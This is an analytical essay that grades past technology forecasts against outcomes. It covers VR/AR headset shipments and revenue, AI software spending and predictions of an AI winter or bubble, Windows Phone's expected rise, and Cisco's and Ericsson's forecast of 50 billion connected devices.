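Digi-Capital's forecasts for the year ahead were much better, partly through luck. It expected the market to bring in $4.4 billion in 2016 and later counted $3.9 billion, according to Digital TV Europe's *AR to be ‘primary driver’ of VR/AR market by 2021*. Virtual reality brought in $2.7 billion instead of $3.8 billion, but augmented reality brought in twice the expected $0.6 billion because of Pokémon Go, a phone game that places cartoon creatures in the camera's view. After that, Digi-Capital expected phones to drive the market. In 2015 Merel had described augmented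 reality as something like "wearing a transparent mobile phone" on the face, so the later forecasts were largely about a different product, though it was still called augmented reality.

The writer at UploadVR was more sceptical. He doubted that augmented reality (AR) could get so large without an affordable breakthrough device, and he wondered whether virtual reality headsets would simply use cameras to add AR features, as headset makers later did.

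Merel had also hoped that Apple would announce an augmented reality device with its traditional phrase "one more thing". Apple's chief executive used those words in June 2023 to introduce the Vision Pro, a $3,499 headset. Apple had 5.2% of the market in 2024, which is roughly 400,000 headsets.

### Facebook's goal and its scientist's predictions

In October 2017 Mark Zuckerberg told developers that Facebook wanted to get a billion people into virtual reality. Like his 2014 prediction, the goal had no date, but it is still a long way off. Ten years of headset shipments at the level of the industry's best year would total about 112 million.

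Michael Abrash, the chief scientist of Oculus, made a riskier prediction in October 2016, when he described the headset he expected in five years. The Quest 2, Facebook's best-selling headset in 2021, is a fair comparison.

| Feature | Abrash's prediction for 2021 | Quest 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per eye | About 4,000 × 4,000 | 1,832 × 1,920 |
| Sharpness | 30 pixels per degree | About 20 |
| Field of view | 140 degrees | About 95 degrees |
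| Focus | Adjusts to distance | Fixed |
| Eye tracking | Yes | No |
| Main controls | Hand-held controllers | Hand-held controllers |
| Cable to a computer | Not needed | Not needed |

Abrash was right about the controls and the cable but too optimistic about the optics, although his size errors for sharpness and field of view are both below 0.2. By 2021, professional headsets costing thousands of dollars had reached his figure for sharpness and included eye tracking. The Vision Pro brought roughly the same combination to consumers in February 2024, which gives a delay ratio of at most 1.5. His capability forecasts were therefore far more accurate than the sales forecasts from the same year.

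### How many headsets companies shipped

The most widely quoted estimates of device shipments come from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. IDC counts headsets and glasses with displays in one category, and smart glasses without displays, which have speakers and usually a camera, in another. It often adds the two together in its press releases.

The first tally peaked at 11.2 million in 2021, during the pandemic. In December 2025 Llamas and Ubrani (2025), in *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports*, expected shipments of all these devices to reach 14.5 million that year, up 41.6%. This sounds like a recovery, but they also expected headsets to fall 42.8% while everything else grew 211.2%. They did not give the number of headsets, but these percentages are enough to calculate it. If *h* is headsets and *g* is glasses in 2024, in millions:

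*h* + *g* = 14.5 ÷ 1.416 = 10.24

0.572*h* + 3.112*g* = 14.5

The solution is *h* = 6.8 and *g* = 3.4.

| Shipments | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headsets | 6.8 million | 3.9 million |
| Smart glasses, with or without displays | 3.4 million | 10.6 million |
| Total | 10.2 million | 14.5 million |

IDC published those percentages three weeks before the end of the year, but later data changed them little. Ubrani and Llamas (2026), in *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*, slightly raised the estimate of total growth, and the new figure implies about 14.8 million devices. They also reported that Meta's Quest headsets had fallen 42.3%.

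Other firms count more headsets. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated that virtual reality shipments fell only 28% in 2025, which would leave 4.9 million if applied to IDC's figure for 2024. Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments to fall 12 percent in 2026* reports that the research firm Omdia forecast 6.2 million headsets and display glasses for 2026, a fall of 12%. This implies that Omdia counted about 7 million in 2025. If roughly a tenth of those were glasses, as in the first half of that year, around 6 million were headsets.

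IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 show how much the product mix has changed. The second-quarter figures are from *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, and the first-quarter figure for glasses without displays is from Ubrani's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026). The other first-quarter figures follow by subtraction from the half-year total.

| Shipments | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | Second quarter against a year earlier |
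|---|---|---|---|
| Headsets | | 0.55 million | −23.3% |
| Glasses with displays | | 0.51 million | +75.7% |
| Headsets and display glasses together | 1.32 million | 1.05 million | +5.1% |
| Glasses without displays | 2.25 million | 2.49 million | +54% |
| Total | 3.57 million | 3.55 million | +35.3% |

The two firms disagree on whether the market grew. IDC's quarterly growth rates imply that shipments of headsets and display glasses rose about 39% in the first half of 2026. *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Omdia's count fell 38.7%, to 1.9 million. The firms' totals for 2026 are fairly close, but for the first half of 2025 Omdia counted about 3.1 million devices and IDC only about 1.7 million. It would be impossible to score a forecast of modest growth or decline with data like these, but Goldman's forecast can still be scored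 because its error is much larger than this disagreement.

### Goldman's error in units

The size error depends on which devices count towards the 125 million.

| What counts | Shipped in 2025 | Forecast too high by | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headsets only | 3.9 million | 32 times | 1.5 |
| Headsets and glasses with displays | About 5.5 million | 23 times | 1.4 |
| All headsets and smart glasses | 14.5 million | 9 times | 0.9 |

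*The middle row is an estimate. IDC's growth rates imply that headsets made up about 71% of its first tally in 2025, and 3.9 ÷ 0.71 is about 5.5.*

Omdia's higher headset count would reduce the first size error only to 1.3. Goldman's forecast was 11 times even the 2021 peak, so its choice of year does not explain the error.

Goldman was very wrong about how many people would want a headset, but price does not explain the miss, because its price forecast was roughly right. It suggested that headset prices might fall as fast as those of earlier devices, which had dropped 5% to 13% a year. The first Oculus headset for consumers cost $599 in 2016 and needed a powerful computer. The Quest 2 cost $299 in 2020 and did not need one. Even without counting the computer, the price had fallen about 14% a year. In 2025 Meta's cheapest model was still $299, below the $360 implied by Goldman's base case.

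### Revenue below the lowest scenario

Nobody publishes accounts for the whole industry, so the revenue test relies on Meta's. Its Reality Labs division makes Quest headsets and smart glasses and sells software and content. The division took in $2.21 billion in 2025, according to Auganix's *Reality Labs Burns $19 Billion in 2025*. IDC put Meta's share of all headset and smart-glasses shipments that year at 72.2%. If other companies earned as much per device, the industry's revenue would have been about $3.1 billion.

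This estimate is probably too low, because Apple's headset costs several times as much as Meta's and app developers keep most of what customers pay for their apps. A much more generous estimate would value all 14.5 million devices at $500 each, for $7.3 billion of hardware. Adding the full $8 billion of software from Goldman's lowest scenario brings the total to about $15 billion, still a third below that scenario's $23 billion. A grader could get a higher figure by including advertising and games on phones, but Goldman's hardware forecast covered only devices worn on the head.

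Goldman's highest scenario was eight times its lowest, but the range left out the larger uncertainty about whether most people would want a headset at all. All three scenarios assumed that headsets would become a mass-market product and differed over how soon. Even "delayed uptake" meant $15 billion of hardware, slightly more than the $14 billion that Goldman gave for the game console market. Sales instead peaked in 2021 and then fell by more than half, which none of the scenarios allowed for.

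Goldman attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so it never claimed that the outcome would fall between them. Even a well-calibrated 90% range misses one time in ten. But a client could reasonably have read "delayed uptake" as the bad case, and revenue, on the $3.1 billion estimate, was less than a seventh of what that scenario projected. A better low case would have been modeled on gadgets that stayed niche products instead of on a slower version of smartphone adoption.

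### A rebound due next year

Headset analysts have also been too optimistic over much shorter horizons. In March 2025, IDC (2025) forecast that headsets and display glasses would fall 12% that year because of delayed product launches, then grow 87% in 2026 and pass the 2021 peak of 11.2 million. IDC correctly predicted a decline in 2025, but it was closer to 27% on the figures derived above. In December, IDC still expected headsets to rebound in 2026 as new devices came out.

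The predicted rebound did not happen. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, based on data to June 2026, projects that the combined market will grow only 9.5% in 2026, to about 6 million units, and that mixed reality headsets will fall 27.2%. The March 2025 forecast for 2026 was therefore too high by a factor of at least 1.9, a size error of about 0.27 or more over less than two years.

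IDC now expects the jump in 2027, when it forecasts that shipments will grow 78.6% to roughly 10.7 million, still short of the 2021 peak. Omdia expects only 6.5 million that year. Comparing each forecast with that firm's own count should show by early 2028 which was closer.

Sales were weak in 2026 partly because Meta raised Quest prices in April, after memory chips became more expensive. IDC also blames inflation in the United States. In 2018, Digi-Capital forecast modest growth for virtual reality, but revenue fell. It blamed phone makers' decision to stop bundling headsets with new phones and the delay of the first Oculus Quest from the 2018 holidays to the following spring. Each of these events was hard to foresee, but such setbacks were common enough that forecasters could have allowed for them. Analysts seem to have assumed that every announced device would arrive on time and sell well.

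Shipments rose strongly up to 2021, and IDC recorded 10% growth in 2024, so a forecaster who predicted a decline every year would also have been wrong in some years.

### What Meta spent

Meta's Reality Labs division lost $83.6 billion from 2020 to 2025 on revenue of $11.8 billion, according to Outlook Respawn, so Meta spent about eight dollars for every dollar the division took in. The division lost another $4.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), $4.6 billion in the second and $4.13 billion in the third, bringing the total since the start of 2020 to about $96 billion. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) gives a total of nearly $88 billion by the middle of 2026, which is lower than these figures imply, apparently because it starts from late 2020, when Meta began to report the division separately.

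These losses include smart glasses and other wearables as well as virtual reality. By early 2026, those wearables accounted for about 70% of the division's spending. Meta does not publish separate accounts for headsets.

Meta has predicted its own spending, which it largely controls, much better than analysts predicted headset sales. In January 2026 Meta said the division's losses that year would be similar to the $19.2 billion of 2025, and by October it expected $18 billion to $19 billion, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

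Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" in virtual reality, and that he expected the division's losses to fall to about $15 billion in 2027. Meta's next device, due in spring 2027, is a $1,299.99 pair of virtual reality glasses that weighs about 100 grams and connects by cable to a small computer. GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3* quotes him as still believing that virtual reality is a step on the way to everyday holographic glasses.

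### Whether smart glasses rescue the forecasts

A defender of the 2016 forecasts could say that they correctly predicted people would buy computers to wear on their faces, but were wrong about the form those computers would take. Meta, which made the biggest bet on these devices, had 69.2% of the combined market in the first quarter of 2026. Goldman listed Google Glass, a light frame with a small display, among its augmented reality devices, so its forecast was not limited to bulky headsets. Merel had also argued that a device people could wear anywhere would outsell one that kept them in the living room. Omdia analyst Qiran Ju similarly thinks current buyers will give up some immersion for convenience.

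IDC underestimated the market's growth. In March 2026 it forecast that the whole market, including glasses, would grow 33.5% that year, but shipments rose 70.5% in the first half. Growth has since slowed, and TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) reported the first decline in China.

The argument against counting these glasses is that most of them neither create a virtual world nor add anything to the wearer's view of the real one. In the second quarter of 2026, 70% of the devices IDC counted had no display. They play sound, take pictures and let the wearer talk to an AI assistant, so they are most like headphones and cameras. IDC classes them as wearable devices rather than headsets. They also can't run most of the software Goldman expected people to buy, such as immersive games, virtual seats at live events and tours of houses for sale.

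The case for counting glasses with displays is stronger. Most of their recent growth has come from models that plug into another device and show films or games on a large virtual screen, which is close to one of Goldman's nine uses. A fair grader would probably count glasses with displays and exclude those without. On that count, Goldman's forecast was 23 times too high. This is mostly a direction error, because Goldman did not forecast the best-selling product.

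Counting the whole market would change the miss to a long timing error. IDC expects that market to grow 26.5% a year from 2026 to 2030, to about 50 million devices in 2030. If growth continued at that rate, shipments would reach 125 million in about 2034, nineteen years after the start of 2016 instead of ten, for a delay ratio of roughly 1.9.

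## Money spent on artificial intelligence

Most analysts who forecast spending on artificial intelligence in the 2010s forecast too little, unlike headset analysts, who forecast far too much. The size of their error depends on whether they were counting investment (the money that companies and their backers put in), revenue (what customers pay) or economic effect (the extra output or saved cost that follows). Phrases such as "AI spending" and "AI value" often left readers unsure which of these the analysts meant.

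### AI software revenue in 2025

Tractica, a market research firm, published at least six forecasts of the revenue companies worldwide would earn from AI software in 2025. The first was *Artificial Intelligence Revenue to Reach $36.8B by 2025* (2016). Tractica forecast more than three times as much in *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $126.0 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* (2020).

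Another research firm's estimate serves as a rough outcome. Futurum's *AI Software Market Shows Strong Growth as Organizations Accelerate AI Adoption* (2025) put the market for AI software and tools at $127.1 billion in 2024 and forecast growth of 28.2% a year, which gives about $163 billion for 2025.

| Tractica forecast | Starting estimate | Forecast for 2025 | Implied growth a year | Size error |
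|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.64 billion in 2016 | $36.8 billion | 57% | −0.65 |
| May 2017 | $1.4 billion in 2016 | $59.8 billion | 52% | −0.44 |
| December 2017 | $3.2 billion in 2016 | $89.8 billion | 45% | −0.26 |
| 2018 | $8.1 billion in 2018 | $105.8 billion | 44% | −0.19 |
| May 2019 | $9.5 billion in 2018 | $118.6 billion | 43% | −0.14 |
| January 2020 | $10.1 billion in 2018 | $126.0 billion | 43% | −0.11 |

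The last forecast, made six years ahead, was 23% too low, a much smaller error than those of the headset forecasts. But the two firms may define AI software differently, so the smaller errors in the table are weak evidence of accuracy.

The forecasts got closer mainly because Tractica kept raising its starting point. Its estimate of 2016 revenue rose fivefold between the first report and *Artificial Intelligence Software Market Reach $89.8 Billion Annual Worldwide Revenue by 2025* (2017), while the growth rate it assumed fell. In *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $118.6 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* (2019), Tractica explained a later increase partly by faster adoption than it had expected. That may be true of 2018, but adoption after 2016 can't have changed that year's sales, so Tractica must have counted more products as AI or found sales it had missed. Its definition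 was broad enough to allow this, since *Artificial Intelligence Software Revenue to Reach 59.8 Billion Worldwide by 2025* covered revenue from both "direct and indirect" uses of the software.

### Three errors for one forecast

IDC forecast spending on AI systems, including hardware, software and services. THE Journal's *AI and Cognitive Systems Spending to Hit $12.5 Billion Worldwide* (2017) reported that IDC expected $46 billion in 2020, which was close to IDC's August 2020 estimate of about $50 billion. In September 2018 IDC forecast $77.6 billion for 2022, and its *Worldwide spending on artificial intelligence systems will grow to nearly $35.8 billion* (2019) gave almost the same figure, $79.2 billion.

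IDC later published several totals for 2022. IDC (2023) put AI software at $64 billion, excluding generative AI, which writes text or makes images. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) implies $121 billion for "AI-centric" systems, which could not work without AI. IDC (2022) expected nearly $450 billion when it included products in which AI plays a smaller part.

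| What counts as AI in 2022 | Total | The 2018 forecast of $77.6 billion was | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | $64 billion | 1.2 times too high | 0.08 |
| AI-centric software, hardware and services | $121 billion | 1.6 times too low | −0.19 |
| Everything that includes some AI | $450 billion | 5.8 times too low | −0.76 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison because it is closest to what IDC forecast in 2018. But a grader could choose other official IDC figures that make the forecast look too optimistic or far too cautious.

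The one-year software forecasts were much more accurate. In November 2021, Gartner (2021) forecast AI software revenue of $62.5 billion for 2022, 2% below the figure IDC later reported.

### Where the money went

Forecasters expected businesses to buy AI for specific tasks. IDC's *Cognitive and Artificial Intelligence Systems Worldwide Spending Through 2021* highlighted automated customer service, security threat detection, medical diagnosis and machine maintenance. Gartner (2018) thought much of the demand would go to "thousands of narrowly focused, specialist suppliers".

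Much more of the money went into data centres and their chips than into AI software. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reported capital spending of roughly $410 billion in 2025, about two and a half times Futurum's figure for AI software. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

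Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter. Published totals can also be wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University, puts Google's 2025 capital spending at more than $150 billion, but the company's own quarterly reports add up to about $91 billion.

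Tractica was probably right about what most AI software would look like, at least until 2024. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took in $3.7 billion in 2024. This was about 3% of Futurum's total, so most of the revenue must still have come from other products, including AI features in ordinary business software. But an investor who used Tractica's nearly correct total as a guide to the whole AI industry and bought shares in specialist software firms would have missed the chipmaker Nvidia, which in July 2025 became the first public company worth $4 trillion.

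A forecast can also come true while giving a poor idea of the amount. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Will Pass $300 Billion by 2026* (2022) appeared in September, eleven weeks before ChatGPT came out. The four companies will exceed that total by themselves this year even if only half of their capital spending is for AI. The forecast is correct however far spending goes beyond $300 billion, because it predicted only that spending would pass that amount.

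### The AI winter

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, as they did in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, predicted another in an essay that VentureBeat republished as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018).

His main argument was that deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, did not improve in proportion to the computing power used. Image classifiers had stopped gaining much once they used about 100 times the computation of AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom. He also thought self-driving cars were going badly, and cited the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona. He saw a sign of fading confidence in the researcher Andrew Ng posting on Twitter a third as often as in 2016, but one person's posting rate is weak evidence.

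Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is "almost certain" to happen eventually but which nobody can time, and he gave no date for it. Five months later, Piekniewski (2018) wrote in *AI winter* that hype was a lagging indicator and that the bubble would take a while to deflate.

He was right to doubt General Motors' 2019 date for driverless taxis. In the same post he wrote that, as far as he knew, *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that earlier AI programs had failed to beat, was still unsolved. Three days later he added a note that OpenAI had beaten it.

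Tractica's *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $105.8 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* (2018) discussed the same evidence, including the fatal Uber self-driving car crash and a possible deep learning bottleneck, but drew the opposite conclusion and raised its revenue forecast.

Stanford HAI's investment figures can help score the prediction of an AI winter. The broad total includes acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings, while the narrower total covers private funding such as venture capital.

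| Year | All corporate AI investment | Private investment only |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $360.7 billion | $145.4 billion |
| 2022 | $253.3 billion | $113.0 billion |
| 2023 | $201.0 billion | $104.3 billion |
| 2024 | $253.0 billion | $151.5 billion |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion | $344.7 billion |

If a winter means that annual investment falls by at least half, the broad total came close, falling 44% from 2021 to 2023, though private investment fell only 28%. The private figure is probably the better guide because the broad total includes acquisitions, which mostly move money from a buyer to a company's previous owners. A few large deals can also change the broad total substantially. Even at its 2023 low, the broad total was two and a half times the $79.6 billion of 2018, so someone who stopped investing when Piekniewski's essay came out would have missed far more growth than decline.

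Rodney Brooks gave a similar warning at the start of 2024. IFLScience's *The AI winter is coming in 2024, a top scientist predicts* quotes him as writing "Get your thick coats now" because there "may be" another AI winter "just around the corner." Investment nearly tripled over the next two years. Because Brooks wrote "may," his warning was not strictly false, but a reader who acted on it would have been badly wrong about 2024 and 2025.

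### What customers pay

OpenAI's revenue rose to about $13 billion in 2025, beating the company's own target, but it spent $34 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was still far from making a profit (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Growth then seems to have stalled. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that annualized revenue was the same as two months earlier, and that revenue for the quarter was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal projections.

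Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has overtaken it. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as profitable on an adjusted basis. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports revenue about twelve times that of a year earlier and an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Both descriptions can be true because adjusted profits leave out some costs.

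OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $26.8 billion in the third quarter, about 13% of what the four large companies invested. The comparison is crude because cloud companies also rent computers to thousands of other customers and use AI to sell advertising. But adding everyone's AI revenue together would count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay much of what they earn to cloud companies for computing.

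### Value and output

The largest figures forecast in the 2010s were for AI's economic effect. In 2018, Gartner forecast that AI would produce $3.9 trillion of "business value" in 2022, counting new revenue, lower costs and better customer experience. That is 63 times the AI software revenue Gartner later forecast for the same year. The two figures are compatible, because a program can save its buyer far more than it costs. But nobody measures the business value AI produces, so the 2018 forecast still can't be scored, even though its date has passed.

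Two well-known forecasts of AI's effect on economic output have a target date of 2030. In 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could make world output up to 14% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, a gain of $15.7 trillion. In 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute forecast that AI would add about $13 trillion by 2030, or roughly 1.2 percentage points of growth a year.

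McKinsey also expected around 70% of companies to have adopted some form of AI by 2030. In its own 2025 survey, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. The survey probably over-represents companies that are keen on AI, but this part of the forecast still looks likely to come true early.

The effect on output is much less certain. Stanford HAI's review covers studies of single tasks, whole firms and national economies:

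- Customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues an hour, and software developers completed 26% more code changes.
- Experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI in a 2025 experiment by METR, a research group. METR later judged that AI probably did speed up developers by the end of that year.
- Adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% in a study of 12,000 European firms.
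- A survey of 6,000 executives in four countries found wide use of AI but very little gain in productivity so far.
- US productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade.

The extra 1.3 points in the US figure almost match the yearly boost McKinsey forecast. This is weak evidence for the forecast, because it covers one good year in one country and productivity can jump for reasons unrelated to AI.

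If AI added almost nothing to world output before 2025, it would have to add 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points to growth in each of the six years to 2030 to reach the total of 14% to 16% that PwC and McKinsey forecast. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projected that AI would add 0.2 to 1.3 points a year in the seven largest advanced economies. AI has improved quickly since then, so the upper limit may be too low. Even so, PwC and McKinsey were probably too optimistic about how soon these gains would come.

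Official output figures miss most of the value Americans get from generative AI, because most users pay little or nothing for it. Researchers estimated that value at $172 billion a year in early 2026 by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month.

A grader in 2030 will also be unable to observe how the world economy would have grown without AI. The best substitute is probably a long-range growth forecast published before 2017, corrected for the pandemic. Someone should choose the forecast and the correction now, because by 2030 both sides will know which choice helps them.

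### Whether the spending is a bubble

People who call AI a bubble may mean that the technology will disappoint or that investors are paying too much. *AI winter and AI bubble* (Nerlich, 2025) describes people asking which the critics meant, and whether to compare AI to the Dutch tulip craze or the railway mania of the 1840s. Many British railway investors lost their money, but trains kept running on the lines they had paid for.

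The clearest warning sign is that the spending leaves little cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four large companies had $62 billion left after capital spending in the twelve months to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. In the last quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in.

The equipment also wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the quarter went on servers and networking gear, which it generally expects to use for six years. Suppose the other companies buy a similar mix and their buildings last twenty years on average. The yearly cost of replacing what they buy in 2026 would then be:

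(0.65 × $730 billion ÷ 6) + (0.35 × $730 billion ÷ 20) ≈ $92 billion

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would add another $126 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic now have combined annualized revenue of about $131 billion, and they have to pay for staff, electricity and research as well as computers.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, eleven times its current annualized revenue. Only about half of that falls due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue grew by about a third, it would cover those payments but no other expenses.

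This is much less alarming for a company whose revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reported that Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand and brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. He noted that its growth slowed in the third quarter.

Demand also looks strong elsewhere. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reported rapid growth in both companies' cloud businesses. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies rather than a lack of customers.

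Customers clearly want the product, so the comparison with tulips seems wrong. The comparison with railways is harder to dismiss because revenue has to keep growing very fast to pay for what the companies have already ordered. OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn shows that such growth can stop without much warning.

Neither side usually makes a forecast that anyone could score. With a probability attached, a bubble forecast could use resolution criteria such as these:

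*True if the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in any calendar year up to 2030 is no more than half that of the highest earlier year.*

Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on the threshold. A 2021 prediction that corporate AI investment would fall 40% within two years would have been right, but a prediction of a 50% fall would have been wrong. Forecasts of a crash in share prices need separate criteria, because prices can collapse while companies keep building.

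Optimists could use a forecast from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He said in October that the company's cloud division "can grow north of 40%" in both 2027 and 2028 and could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Amazon publishes the division's revenue every quarter, so anyone could check his forecast if he replaced "can" with "will" and added a probability. Jassy and the pessimists could both be right if the cloud division met his targets and the four companies then halved their spending in 2029.

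## Computing platforms

A platform is a technology that other companies build products on and reach users through. The iPhone is a platform because developers write apps for it and sell them in Apple's store. Cloud services that rent out computing power are also platforms.

The owner of a successful platform can charge everyone who builds on it, so companies and analysts made many forecasts about which platform would come next. Facebook hoped it would be virtual reality.

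### Windows Phone

In February 2011 Nokia, then the world's largest phone maker, agreed to replace Symbian, its own operating system, with Microsoft's Windows Phone. Within two months IDC and Gartner had forecast that Windows Phone would overtake the iPhone by 2015. The IDC forecast figures below come from MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015* (2011), and Gartner's come from Mackie's *Windows Phone To Leapfrog Apple for No. 2 Mobile OS in 2015* (2011). The outcomes come from IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market Will See the First Single-Digit Growth Year on Record*, published in December 2015.

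| System | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Gartner's forecast for 2015 | Share in 2015 | IDC's size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 45.4% | 48.8% | 81.2% | −0.25 |
| Windows Phone | 20.9% | 19.5% | 2.2% | 0.98 |
| iPhone | 15.3% | 17.2% | 15.8% | −0.01 |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | 11.1% | Under 0.8% | Over 1.2 |

Both firms seem to have assumed that Nokia would keep its market share when it switched from Symbian to Windows Phone. IDC gave Symbian 20.9% of the market in 2011 and Windows Phone the same share in 2015. Gartner's figures were 19.2% and 19.5%. The firms' agreement was weak evidence because both forecasts depended on Nokia's deal.

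Redmond Magazine's *Smartphone Market To Grow* (2011) quoted Larry Dignan of the news site ZDNet, who warned that Nokia was "essentially taking a year off" while its rivals kept releasing phones, and that customers who left might not come back. IDC also acknowledged the risk when it repeated its forecast in June, adding the condition "assuming that Nokia's transition to Windows Phone goes smoothly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011).

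That condition makes the forecast hard to grade. If a rough transition cancels the forecast, IDC could hardly have been wrong, because a low share would show that the transition had gone badly. IDC could have given the condition a probability instead. Suppose it had put the chance of a smooth transition at 50%, and expected a 20% share with a smooth transition and 3% without one. The average is 11.5%, which would have put Windows Phone fourth, behind BlackBerry.

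Windows Phone's share fell from IDC's estimate of 5.5% for 2011 to 2.2% instead of rising, so this was a direction error. Gartner (2015) blamed an undesirable brand and a weak "ecosystem", mainly the apps and services available for the phones. Developers write first for the systems with the most users, and users prefer the systems with the most apps, so a small latecomer struggles to attract either. IDC mostly blamed the shortage of other manufacturers willing to make Windows phones.

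Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014. In July 2015 it wrote off about $7.6 billion of the business's value and announced up to 7,800 job cuts, mainly in phones. It stopped supporting Windows 10 Mobile in January 2020, after a last extension of about a month, reported in ITPro's *Microsoft unexpectedly extends Windows 10 Mobile support* (2019). A delay ratio is meaningless for a product that no longer exists. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives Android 74% of smartphone sales, the iPhone 21% and Huawei's HarmonyOS 5%.

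### Fifty billion connected devices

In Ericsson's *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband* (2010), Hans Vestberg, chief executive of the Swedish network equipment maker, first described 50 billion connected devices as a "vision" with no date. Two months later, Ericsson's *CEO to shareholders* (2010) gave the date as 2020. Vestberg cited the growth of mobile broadband and a survey in which people called $29 to $46 a month an acceptable price for connecting extra devices.

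The American network equipment maker Cisco published the same number a year later, with a method. Its chief futurist, Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, forecast 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. He started from 500 million devices in 2003 and a finding by Chinese researchers that the internet doubled in size every 5.32 years. But that rule gives a far smaller number for 2020:

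500 million × 2<sup>17 ÷ 5.32</sup> ≈ 4.6 billion

For 2010 the rule gives 1.25 billion, almost exactly a tenth of the 12.5 billion Evans stated. The difference could come from a misplaced decimal point, although he attributed the 12.5 billion to the explosive growth of smartphones and tablets. Doubling 12.5 billion every five years gives 50 billion in 2020, so the forecast depended almost entirely on that starting figure.

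IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) reported 21.7 billion connected devices at the end of 2020. About 10 billion were phones and computers, and the other 11.7 billion were things such as meters, cars and speakers. The 50 billion forecast has a size error of 0.36.

By 2016, forecasters had evidence that the forecast of 50 billion devices by 2020 was too high. IEEE Spectrum's *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020* (2016) reported that the research firm IHS Markit counted 17.6 billion devices at the time, well short of the 25 billion Evans had forecast for 2015. Evans had already cut his 2020 forecast to 30 billion. Other firms had also published lower numbers, but some of those numbers excluded phones and computers.

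| Forecast for 2020 | Phones and computers included? | Devices forecast | Actual | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans, 2011 | Yes | 50 billion | 21.7 billion | 0.36 |
| Evans, 2016 | Probably | 30 billion | 21.7 billion | 0.14 |
| IHS Markit, 2016 | Yes | 30.7 billion | 21.7 billion | 0.15 |
| Gartner, 2016 | No | 20.8 billion | 11.7 billion | 0.25 |
| IDC, 2016 | No | 28.1 billion | 11.7 billion | 0.38 |

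IDC's forecast looks much more cautious than Cisco's but was slightly further from the outcome, even though its horizon was less than half as long. Gartner's forecast also seemed cautious when it was published. The Register (2015) contrasted it with the forecasts of Cisco and Ericsson, saying that the two companies "worship at the Church of 50-billion-things".

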